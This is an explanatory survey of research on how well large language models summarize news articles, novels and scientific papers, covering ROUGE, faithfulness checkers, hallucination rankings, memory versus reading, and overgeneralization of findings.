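Until about 2022, the leading systems learned to summarize from thousands of articles and their reference summaries. Large language models needed only an instruction, so they didn't have to imitate the references. Their summaries showed how little ROUGE scores reflected what readers liked.

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with two earlier kinds of system. One, BRIO, was trained on the reference summaries and had some of the highest ROUGE scores at the time. The other, T0, was trained on many tasks, including summarization. The researchers used 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, because the old ones might have been in GPT-3's training data. Three people read each set of summaries and chose the best and the worst.

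By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, while BRIO's was best for 36% and 20%. But when Goyal and colleagues scored the systems on 500 older articles from each benchmark, GPT-3's ROUGE-L score was lower than BRIO's by about 7 points for CNN, 11 for the Daily Mail and 20 for XSum. GPT-3 even scored below the published figures for using an article's first three sentences as its summary.

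BRIO's ROUGE advantage was largest on the BBC articles, where readers liked its summaries least. Readers who disliked these summaries often said they were misleading or wrong, as one would expect from a system trained on XSum references.

Readers clearly preferred GPT-3 overall, but not for every article. The three readers unanimously chose it as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Goyal and colleagues had deliberately not defined a good summary, and the readers' explanations showed that they valued different things.

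Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate summaries by ten language models along with the reference summaries. On XSum, the raters judged 37% of the references faithful, compared with 97% of the summaries by the best model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When they showed this model five XSum references as examples, its figure dropped to 77%. This is good evidence that systems learn from the references to add unsupported details.

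Training to follow instructions mattered more than size. A small GPT-3 model with this training produced more coherent and relevant summaries than a model without it that was about 500 times as large. The large model often failed to follow the request, and after one summary it added an irrelevant question about the article's main idea. Its low ratings may reflect this failure more than a lack of understanding.

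Because the references were so poor, Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers to summarize 100 articles in about 50 words each. Readers compared these with the best model's summaries without knowing who had written which. Overall, they liked the two equally, though some readers consistently preferred the writers' summaries and others the model's.

The passages that the model copied word for word from the article averaged 12 words, while the writers' averaged 2. In a sample that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, the writers never copied a whole sentence, and they replaced details with a general statement more often than the model did. Brown and Day found that older students used this rule more than younger ones. The model's method was closer to copying and deleting. One of the freelance writers also took part in the comparison and preferred the model's summary 57% of the time,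 despite rarely copying in their own summaries.

Readers liked the model's summaries as much as the writers', but that doesn't show that the model understood the articles as the writers did. Readers were judging whether a summary was good, and well-chosen phrases copied from a news article can make as good a summary as new words.

Better references made ROUGE more useful. With XSum's original references, systems that people rated as more faithful tended to have slightly lower ROUGE-L scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those references with the freelance writers' summaries, the relationship became clearly positive. ROUGE also ranked systems fairly well for relevance on CNN/Daily Mail, with a correlation of 0.72. ROUGE scores averaged over many articles can therefore help researchers choose between systems, even though Kryściński and colleagues found that the score of any one summary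 is close to meaningless.

### Checking each claim against the source

Newer measures of faithfulness estimate whether the source supports each sentence or claim in a summary, so they don't need a reference summary. SummaC, a widely used example, finds the source sentence that best supports each summary sentence, then averages the scores. Other methods first use a language model to split the summary into separate claims. Some researchers instead score a summary by the questions that can be answered from it.

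The migraine trial report shows how claim checking differs from ROUGE. In this example, the reference is the good summary, "The drug reduced headaches in a twelve-week trial, though not in patients over 65." The table adds a fourth candidate, the report's opening sentence, which states only that researchers gave 600 adults a drug or a placebo for twelve weeks.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Claims that the report supports |
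|---|---|---|
| Good | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| Exception reversed | 86% | 1 of 2 |
| Exception dropped | 59% | 2 of 2 |
| Opening sentence, copied | 13% | 1 of 1 |

Claim checking catches the reversed exception, which barely lowers the ROUGE score. But it gives a perfect score to the summary that omits the exception and to a copied sentence that leaves out whether the drug worked, so researchers also have to measure coverage. Even then, the first three sentences of a news article would probably score well on both. Kryściński and colleagues note that books and legal documents don't have the same layout, so they make a harder test.

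The checking programs can be wrong, too. Goyal and colleagues tried several on GPT-3's summaries and got low scores for most of the collections, although they had rarely found errors when reading the summaries themselves. In general, systems that used more of their own words scored lower. A checker with this bias rewards copying for the same reason ROUGE does.

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported statements, runs the best-known ranking. It asks each model to summarize a set of unpublished articles, and its own checking program gives every summary a score between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a "hallucination", the usual term for unsupported content. If a model refuses to summarize an article, that article doesn't count towards the model's hallucination rate, so Vectara reports refusals separately.

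In August 2025, Vectara reported hallucination rates near zero for the leading models, including 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini. It then replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, including medical, legal and technical texts. The lowest rate on the new set was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, was at 13.6%.

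Stronger models have not changed this much. In March 2026, Vectara's checker found something unsupported in 10.4% of summaries by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). In Vectara's May table, reproduced by CodingFleet (2026), the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 12.0%. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

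Flash-Lite probably doesn't understand documents better than Gemini 3 Pro. Its better score may be partly due to Vectara's instructions, which include "Do not infer" and "Do not use your internal knowledge". A model that connects two facts in a technical manual, or adds a correct explanation, may have understood more than one that repeats the manual's sentences, but it is more likely to be marked down. Vectara hasn't shown how many of the recorded errors are of this kind, and some are surely plain mistakes.

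The choice of judge and texts also makes a large difference. Because existing checkers were too limited, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Vectara, developed FaithJudge, a language model that is first given examples of errors people have marked in other summaries of the same source. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives o3-mini a rate of 12.5%, about fifteen times its rate on Vectara's old ranking. Of the twelve models listed, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 6.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B did worst, at 20.7%. A faithfulness rate is therefore useful for comparing models on one test but a poor guide to how often a model will make mistakes on other documents.

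### Whether reasoning improves summaries

Many recent models work through a problem step by step before they answer, which has greatly improved their performance in mathematics. If a good summary depends on working out how the parts of a text fit together, the same method might also help with summaries. In December 2025, Yuan and Zhang tested this in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, using 100 documents from each of eight collections, including news, conversations, scientific papers and chapters of novels.

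They gave GPT-4.1 a plain request for a summary and compared the result with those from eight strategies. These included thinking step by step, planning first, extracting key sentences, summarizing a text in chunks, revising a draft, and writing several summaries and choosing the best. They also gave the plain request to o1, o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI models that reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

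When Yuan and Zhang supplied no example summaries, revising a draft and choosing from several produced the summaries most similar to the references. When they supplied two examples, the plain request did best. The three reasoning models' summaries were less similar to the references but more faithful, especially on long documents, and GPT-5's were the most faithful of all.

Across the twelve methods, similarity to the reference summary and faithfulness correlated at −0.69. Yuan and Zhang call this a trade-off between quality and faithfulness, but they measure quality by similarity to the reference. The earlier audits give good reason to doubt that measure, under which a summary better than the journalist's would lose points for differing from it.

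Human ratings of five of the methods are more informative. GPT-5's summaries scored 4.42 out of 5 for faithfulness and 4.48 for completeness, but only 3.17 for conciseness. Extracting key sentences first scored 4.42 for conciseness but 2.77 for completeness. GPT-5 may have kept more content partly by compressing it less. Yuan and Zhang also had a language model rate the summaries, and it gave all five methods between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness. It rated sentence extraction slightly above GPT-5, while people rated GPT-5 clearly higher.

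As Yuan and Zhang raised the amount of reasoning GPT-5 did from minimal to high, its summaries became less faithful, according to two checking programs, and came no closer to the reference summaries. They suggest that the model "over-thinks" and fills in gaps that don't exist.

The results for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, make that explanation less certain. On scientific papers, one checking program scored its summaries 0.88 with no reasoning, 0.98 with a little, and 0.75 with more. The other program gave its highest score to the summaries written with the most reasoning. Because the two disagreed about the same summaries, the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that extra reasoning doesn't reliably help.

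One of their examples shows how a strategy can make a summary worse. An article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks says that pieces for cooking should be two to three inches long, but pieces eaten raw can be longer. GPT-4.1 kept this distinction when given the plain request. When it summarized the article in chunks and then combined the results, it gave two to three inches as the length for all the sticks. Like the migraine summary that left out patients over 65, this summary dropped an exception to a rule.

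## Summaries of novels: reading the book or remembering it

In 2021 OpenAI summarized entire books in chunks, because its GPT-3 model could take in only a few pages at once. Newer models can take in a whole novel. But the novels researchers can freely use are mostly classics, which a model may be able to summarize without being given the text.

### Summarizing a book in stages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize passages of a book, then summarize those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then combined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, combined the results in groups of up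 to eight, and condensed the remaining summaries into one. At each step, the model also received summaries of earlier parts of the book, as far as they would fit.

The last step worked from no more than 1,152 tokens, about 1% of the length of the book. Two hundred passages of 600 tokens make 120,000 tokens. The second stage turned these into about 20 summaries, and the third turned those into about three, each with at most 384 tokens.

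OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented sample summaries of older books that were in GPT-3's training data. Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. On average the model's summaries were much worse than people's, but just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for a summary by a person, and just over 15% scored 5.

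Still, a few were as good as a typical reader's, although no step took in more than a passage or a handful of summaries, so none could have understood the whole book. A person who has read only the chapter summaries in a study guide can often write a decent account of the plot, and the steps may have done something similar. That is a simpler explanation than saying that they understood the book together. A good summary of a book is therefore weak evidence that the summarizer understood the book as a whole.

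The model's mistakes are better evidence of what was missing. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also point out that a novel may build up love or resentment through many small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. In Kintsch and van Dijk's account, readers delete details they don't need for interpreting later parts of a text, but a model can't determine which details those are when it summarizes a passage without the later parts.

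Other failures are harder to explain by the method alone. The model often confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

### Readers who checked the claims

By 2024 some models could take in more than 100,000 tokens, enough for many novels. Checking their summaries was expensive because the checkers had to know the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read novels from 2023 or 2024 for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 of these books, though some models still processed the text in short chunks. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 separate claims, and the readers checked each claim against the book.

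They judged 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries faithful, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral, an open model. A typical Opus summary contained about 23 claims, so about two were wrong, partly wrong or impossible to verify. Only five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout.

Refuting half of the false claims required some inference. According to one summary, a character's father pressured him to join the family business. In the book, the father bribes people so that his son can have the job he wants. A program that looks for a contradicting sentence could easily miss such an error.

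Readers also complained of important omissions in 52% of Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. At least a fifth of Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book. Wu and colleagues' model tended to emphasize earlier material, so how a model receives a text may affect which parts its summary emphasizes.

In NoCha, another test from 2024, models check claims instead of writing summaries. The test contains 1,001 pairs of claims about recent novels. Each pair has one true claim and one false one, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, the best model in the original test, scored 56%, while people who had read the books found the task easy.

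Models have since become better at this kind of checking. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether they can tell faithful summaries of novels from ones with errors, some made naturally by other models and some planted. The score averages the share of faulty summaries a model rejects and the share of faithful ones it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. On texts of about 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67%, GPT-5.2 74% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 83%. Most models did worse as the texts got longer, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher on the longest texts than on the shortest. Models in the study sometimes rejected a faithful summary because it used different words from the novel or left out something minor.

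### Matching each sentence to a chapter

A summary can be faithful throughout and still cover only half the book. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of a novel a summary covers. They treat a summary as a record of what its writer found important, and argue that comparing summaries by people and by models can show whether the two engage with a story in the same way.

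The researchers collected 150 novels that are out of copyright in the United States, from *Candide* to *The Maltese Falcon*, and their Wikipedia plot summaries. The novels average 32 chapters and about 147,000 tokens. Nine models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, then summarized each novel in response to four prompts, producing 5,400 summaries. Two prompts included the full text, and two gave only the title and author. One prompt of each kind also included Wikipedia's guidelines for writing plot summaries.

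To match summaries to chapters, Hicke and colleagues gave another model, GPT-OSS-120b, one chapter of the novel and a numbered list of a summary's sentences. The model had to decide whether each sentence described something that happened in that chapter. They repeated this for every chapter, so a sentence could match several chapters or none. The matching model never had to process a whole novel, the ability the study set out to examine.

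To check the method, two experts matched the Wikipedia summaries of four novels by hand. Their agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they settled their differences by discussion. Against their 172 matches, GPT-OSS-120b had an F1 of 80 out of 100. If its precision and recall were equal, a fifth of its matches were wrong and it missed a fifth of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 88, but GPT-OSS-120b was much cheaper to run on thousands of summaries. A simple method based on shared words scored 22.

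Errors of this size matter less in an average over 150 novels than in a single summary, provided they affect all kinds of summary equally. Four novels are too few to establish that they do. For example, if the matching model had more trouble with vague sentences, it would be less accurate for the kinds of summary that contain more of them.

The table compares the Wikipedia summaries with the averages for all nine models. Position 0 is the start of the novel and 1 is the end.

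| Summaries | Average length in tokens | Chapters skipped | Sentences matching no chapter | Average position of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Wikipedia) | 990 | 22% | 9% | 0.54 |
| Models, full text | 763 | 27% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Models, full text and guidelines | 860 | 27% | 7% | 0.56 |
| Models, title only | 477 | 42% | 23% | 0.53 |
| Models, title and guidelines | 439 | 42% | 24% | 0.53 |

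Models could evidently write a good deal about these novels from memory, since their summaries written from the title alone still mentioned more than half of the chapters. Having the text helped, but the gap between 42% and 27% exaggerates how much, because the title-only summaries were little more than half as long as the others and so had less room to mention every chapter.

Length is less likely to explain the sentences that matched no chapter. The matching model found nothing in the book to match nearly a quarter of the sentences written from memory, compared with 5% to 7% of those written from the text. Hicke and colleagues looked at such sentences and found that smaller models invented more when they didn't have the text. People's unmatched sentences often gave background, such as the year a novel is set.

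Averaged over all four prompts, the three smallest models skipped 43% to 45% of chapters, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 24%, and GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, fewer than people did. GPT 5.4 wrote half of its summaries from the title alone. Those summaries skipped at most about 34% of chapters, because otherwise its average would be above 17% even if the others skipped none. GPT 5.4 could therefore cover most chapters of these novels without being given the text. Its summaries were also longer than people's, averaging 1,187 tokens, but length doesn't guarantee coverage, since Llama 4 Scout's were even longer and skipped 35% of chapters.

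The models were not copying Wikipedia's wording. Hicke and colleagues used BLEU, which scores shared wording from 0 to 100. Pairs of Wikipedia summaries of different novels scored 1.2 on average, while the nine models' summaries averaged between 1.9 and 6.8 when compared with Wikipedia's summaries of the same novels. A model could still have learned the plot from Wikipedia and retold it in other words.

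### Whether it is a mistake to favour the ending

Hicke and colleagues put most weight on the finding that summaries by models given the text favour endings. The averages in the table differ only slightly, as the gap between 0.54 and 0.57 is about one chapter in a 32-chapter novel. But the matches for several models, including GPT 5.4, cluster in the final part of the book, while people's are spread fairly evenly. The researchers take this as a sign that models engage with long texts differently from people, and suggest a link with the known tendency of models to neglect the middle of a long input, called "lost in the middle".

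The title-only summaries are a problem for that interpretation. Their average position, 0.53, is closer to the average for people's summaries than the summaries written from the text are. A model given only the title can't have engaged with the text, so similarity to people on this measure is not a reliable sign of engagement.

Endings may also deserve the extra space. A summary of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, one of the 150 novels, needs several sentences on the last chapters to explain who committed the murder and how. Researchers could find out how much emphasis is too much by asking readers to rate each chapter's importance, as Winograd did with the sentences in his passages.

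The Wikipedia summaries are also an odd standard because many people edit them. An editor who notices that a summary ignores part of the story can add a sentence, so after enough edits the summary may cover the book more evenly than any one reader would. Hicke and colleagues count the many editors as an advantage because no one person's style dominates, but a single shared summary can't show how much readers differ from one another. Kryściński and colleagues found that five people summarizing the same news article agreed on very little. With several independent human summaries of each novel, researchers could test whether models differ from people more than people differ among themselves.

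A summary might still be a poor record of what its author found important. The poor readers in Winograd's study chose important sentences from all parts of a passage, but filled their summaries with material from the beginning. A model's summary could likewise differ from how the model would rank the chapters by importance, and an easy check would be to ask for that ranking separately.

A model's summaries can also differ from people's without showing a failure to understand. GPT 5.4's summaries differ partly because they skip fewer chapters, which is not a flaw. The sentences that match nothing in the novel are more worrying, because many of them are probably false.

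Hicke and colleagues also looked for a cause inside one small model, Qwen 3.5 (9b). As a model writes, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier part of the text a weight that affects how much it contributes to the next word. The researchers recorded these weights while the model summarized the four novels that the experts had matched by hand. For each summary sentence, they found the chapter with the most weight and checked whether the sentence described that chapter.

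It did so 63% of the time, well above chance. With the two full-text prompts, the figures were 86% and 95% for *Carmilla*, a short novel, but only 25% and 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters. The researchers suggest that the model may fail partly because it has trouble directing its attention to the right place in a long book.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from four novels and a model that skipped 45% of chapters, the most of the nine models, so it may not apply to larger ones. Researchers can trace weights to places in the text for only eight of the model's layers. A good summary sentence may also draw on chapters it does not describe, because what a character does early in a novel may make sense only after a later revelation.

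### Reading compared with remembering

A month earlier, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had compared the two kinds of summary directly in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*. For each of 25 famous works, including *Jane Eyre*, *Hamlet* and *The Iliad*, they had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write five summaries from the title and author, and five from the full text with an instruction not to use prior knowledge.

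Both models then acted as judges and compared every summary from memory with every summary from the text. A work gained a point each time the summary from memory was judged more complete and lost a point each time the summary from the text was. With 25 comparisons, a work could score from −25 to 25.

For most works, summaries written from the text beat those written from memory, often with scores below −20. But when Gemini wrote the summaries, *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25, meaning that its summaries from memory won nearly every comparison. With GPT-4.1, the same two works scored between −3 and −25. Summaries from memory also won most of the comparisons for *Ulysses*, and some of those for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book, by a wide margin.

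Fu and colleagues conclude that remembering is sometimes better than reading, but they asked the judges which summary was more complete, not which was more accurate. The judges saw only the two summaries, so an invented duel or love affair could count as extra information. The researchers themselves read some of the summaries of the four exceptional works and generally agreed with the judges, but they did not check every claim, as the readers in Kim and colleagues' study had.

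One of the exceptions also has a mundane explanation. Gemini tended to summarize a text chapter by chapter, and some of its summaries of *The Divine Comedy*, which has many chapters, were incomplete. A summary that stops early is weak evidence of how well its author understood the rest of the text.

The experiment shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model summarized a novel from the text or from memory. If a model can produce a full account of *Ulysses* from its title, a good summary it writes when given the text is almost no evidence that it followed the text.

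Someone who summarizes a novel from memory may still understand it. People often summarize novels they read years ago, and they remember mostly the gist. A model that summarizes *Jane Eyre* given only its title might have learned how the events depend on one another, or it might be repeating a study guide, and we can't tell which from the summary alone. To test whether a model can understand a long text that is new to it, researchers need a way to rule out memory.

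How much models memorize also varies greatly from one title to another. In *Multilingual in Name Only* (2026), all three models tested reproduced the whole plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare", while their overlap with the plots of Urdu classics was close to zero. For the English short story "The Monkey's Paw", a GPT model scored 0.90 out of 1 for the theme but only 0.29 for the plot. The study suggests that the model's training data included discussions of the story, but that the model had not memorized the story itself.

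*FictionalQA* (2025), an experiment with invented events, suggests how discussion could leave such traces. The researchers wrote about the events in several kinds of document, so they knew exactly what a model had been trained on. Models learned more of the facts from varied documents than from plain lists. Reviews, essays, study guides and film summaries all describe the plot of a famous novel, so a model could learn it well without memorizing a page of the book.

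### Controls for memory

The simplest way to rule out memory is to use a text that the model can't have seen. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with writers who supplied short stories they had never shared online and judged the models' summaries of them. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each misrepresented something in more than half of its summaries, and all three had trouble interpreting subtext. The writers were unusually well placed to judge what a story was meant to imply. But unpublished short stories are much easier to obtain than unpublished novels, so this method provides less evidence about very long texts.

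Recently published novels are the usual substitute, as in the studies by Wu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. But a model may have been trained on related books. One of Wu and colleagues' 40 books was *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy. The model had not been trained on the prequel, but its summary included characters who appear only in the trilogy.

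Researchers can also change the text. *∞Bench* (2024), a set of tests on long inputs, replaced the names of main characters and other prominent details to make "fake novels". New names may not be enough to hide a famous book. Wu and colleagues gave their model a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters, including Voldemort, had different names. When the text referred to "you-know-who", the model still wrote "Voldemort" in its summary.

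Changing the plot is a stronger test. Suppose that in an altered *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth refuses Mr Darcy for good and opens a school. A model that follows the text will report the school, while one that relies on memory will still say that she marries him. The editing has to be thorough, since a later chapter that still mentions the wedding could mislead even a model that follows the text. Even a careful edit tests only the changed parts of the plot, because a model could report the school correctly and fill in everything else from memory.

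A prompt that gives only the book's title needs no editing and provides a baseline for each book. If the model does better when it also has the text, that is evidence that the text contributed. The baseline can be surprisingly high. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-3, with no text or summary, matched or beat the best earlier systems on most measures at answering questions about books and films.

The baseline can also be too low. A model may have learned more about a novel in training than it produces from the title, and a few pages of the text may bring out the rest. The improvement would then come partly from memory. A title-only prompt therefore works best alongside one of the other controls. With a recent novel, for example, it can reveal whether the book is still new to the model. The novels of 2023 and 2024 were new to the models that Kim and colleagues tested, but companies may since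 have trained models on the books or on reviews that give away the plot.

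## Papers and a video: what machine summaries overstate and leave out

A model that remembers *Ulysses* can write a good summary of it without following the text in its prompt. Critics of language models more often argue that a bad summary shows a lack of understanding. Gerben Wierda, who writes about IT strategy and architecture, made this argument in 2024 after asking ChatGPT to summarize a paper on pensions. The summary left out a proposal that took up about a quarter of the text. In *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, Wierda concluded that ChatGPT only shortens texts rather than summarizing them, and that there is "a fundamental difference between the two".

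The argument behind this is that summarizing a text takes more than shortening it. The summarizer has to decide what matters, which requires understanding the text. By this argument, ChatGPT had not understood the paper, because it left out something that plainly mattered.

Two steps in the argument are doubtful. A summarizer can sometimes pick out what matters without understanding anything, for example by copying the first three sentences of a news article. A summarizer who can recognize the main point may still leave it out, as poor readers did in Winograd's study.

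"Shortening" is also an odd name for this failure. If ChatGPT had cut every part of the paper to a tenth of its length, the proposal would have taken up about a quarter of the summary. Instead, it must have made a poor choice of which material to keep. It may have favoured points found in most writing about pensions over the one that was new in this paper.

Even if ChatGPT did misunderstand the paper, one omission can't support a claim about all such systems. A system that missed the main point of one text in twenty would still give many users a striking example, and people are more likely to write about a failure than an ordinary success. The case does refute the claim that ChatGPT always finds the main point. Wierda originally wrote that "ChatGPT doesn't summarise", but made the wording less general in September 2024. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times, so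 the example is now mainly of historical interest.

### How a finding loses its limits

Testing summaries systematically requires many texts and a fixed definition of a mistake. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts, the short overviews at the start of scientific papers, and 600 summarized full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from general science journals such as *Nature*, and half from medical journals such as *The Lancet*. The oldest models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2. The newest, which the researchers tested in March 2025, included ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

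The researchers called a conclusion "generalized" if it reported a result in the present tense, recommended an action when the finding only described what had happened, or was a generic, meaning an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". They counted a summary as overgeneralizing if it contained such a conclusion and the original did not.

The tense matters because a report that patients on a drug had fewer headaches may describe 600 people over twelve weeks, but a summary that the drug reduces headaches makes a claim about everyone at any time. In one abstract in the study, about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which also turns an association into a cause.

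The effect is clearest in the medical abstracts. Twenty of the 100 originals contained a generalized conclusion. The table gives the figures for summaries of them by the six models that received all three of the researchers' prompts: a plain request, a request to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
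| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an "ironic rebound", as when a person tries not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. They also tried only one wording. Another might work better, such as a request to report the study's sample and length, which would tell the model which details to keep.

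Peters and Chin-Yee are a little generous in concluding that the Claude models did not overgeneralize significantly. With the plain request, the figure was 19% for Claude 2, 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last is twice the figure for the originals, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Claude models have done less well in Vectara's faithfulness rankings, which count different mistakes.

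### Comparing the models with people

The researchers also had expert summaries of the 100 full articles, all medical, from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service that summarizes research for doctors. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek contained generalized conclusions significantly more often than the articles did, but the experts' summaries did not. Peters and Chin-Yee describe these models' summaries as nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain a generalized conclusion.

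The figure of five is a ratio of odds. If p is the share of summaries with a generalized conclusion, the odds are

p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose 30% of the experts' summaries contained an overgeneralization. Their odds would be 0.43, and multiplying by the study's odds ratio of 4.85 gives 2.08, which corresponds to 68% of the models' summaries. The models would then overgeneralize a little more than twice as often as the experts, which is still a large difference. The comparison also did not include the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

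Another limitation is that Peters and Chin-Yee took each original as the baseline and did not judge whether broader conclusions were justified. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, so 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals had one. The researchers note that top medical journals tend to prefer the past tense. Some of what they counted as overgeneralizing may therefore be a model summarizing a medical trial in the style that most authors in *Nature* or *Science* use for their own results.

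Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, similarly objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what people think summaries are for. A patient usually wants to know what a drug does, and "the drug reduced headaches in a trial" does not quite tell them. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalizing is a necessary part of science and can help the public. But they reply, in effect, that a person who asks only for a summary has not asked the model to extend the text's conclusions.

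The objection is more convincing when a summary changes only the tense than when it drops a limit on the finding. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That sentence omits the 26-week period and the lack of an effect on body mass index, both of which a doctor might want to know.

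Readers may also take more from a broad statement than its writer meant. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which doesn't specify how many patients benefit. They warn that such sentences can lead to overgeneralizing when audiences interpret them differently. A summary can therefore mislead a patient even if the scientist who wrote the paper would accept every word of it.

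People overstate findings too, as the publicity for this research shows. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure is for one model, Llama 3.3, with one prompt, on medical abstracts. The study measured whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were wrong. The headline is also in the present tense, with no limits of time or sample. Nobody would infer from this that the press office can't understand a paper. Press officers have reasons to write like this, and Peters and Chin-Yee expect press officers to overgeneralize more than the experts at *Journal Watch* do.

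### The press office that tried ChatGPT

Another press office, at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also tested ChatGPT. The association publishes *Science* and several related journals, and a small team of writers summarizes forthcoming papers for reporters in a press package called SciPak for short. In December 2023 the team began a year-long trial to see whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could write in the team's style. ChatGPT "did not meet SciPak's standards", according to the team's own account, CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*

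Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, described the method in *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, an interview published by The Last Word on Nothing. The team gave ChatGPT papers that its writers had already covered, using three prompts for each. One was a simple request to say what the study was about, another was for a summary that journalists could follow, and the last was based on the team's own template. The writer who had covered the paper then rated ChatGPT's summaries from one to five for how compelling they were and whether the team could feasibly use them.

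The writers therefore knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own. This is a serious weakness, because they had an obvious interest in the result. Eisenstadt defends the choice by arguing that only someone who knew the paper would notice that a summary had left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. This is a fair point about omissions. But the team could have avoided the bias by asking a second writer to read the paper and rate both summaries without being told which was ChatGPT's.

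One of the mistakes was factual. A paper had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia, but ChatGPT offered the title "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt says that ChatGPT confused correlation with cause several times. She adds that an editor would have had to read the paper to catch the error, so using ChatGPT would have saved no time.

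Eisenstadt's explanation is close to Wierda's. She argues that ChatGPT could "transcribe" research but not "translate" it, because a translator has to master the material and then adapt it while keeping its meaning. As evidence, she says that when the team asked for one summary of two related studies, ChatGPT could focus on only one. It did much better on review articles and commentaries, where a scientist had already interpreted the research for other readers.

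That contrast is more informative than the overall verdict. It resembles the difference Brown and Day found between selecting a topic sentence and inventing one. A review usually includes a statement of what the research amounts to, so a summarizer can find the point there. A summarizer of two separate studies has to work out what they have in common, because neither study includes a sentence about it.

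Eisenstadt had no plans to repeat the trial when she gave the interview, but she thought a shorter, more intensive version would make sense because models change so fast. Her results are for the ChatGPT of 2023 and 2024. All ten models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are also out of date.

### A character that three newer systems left out

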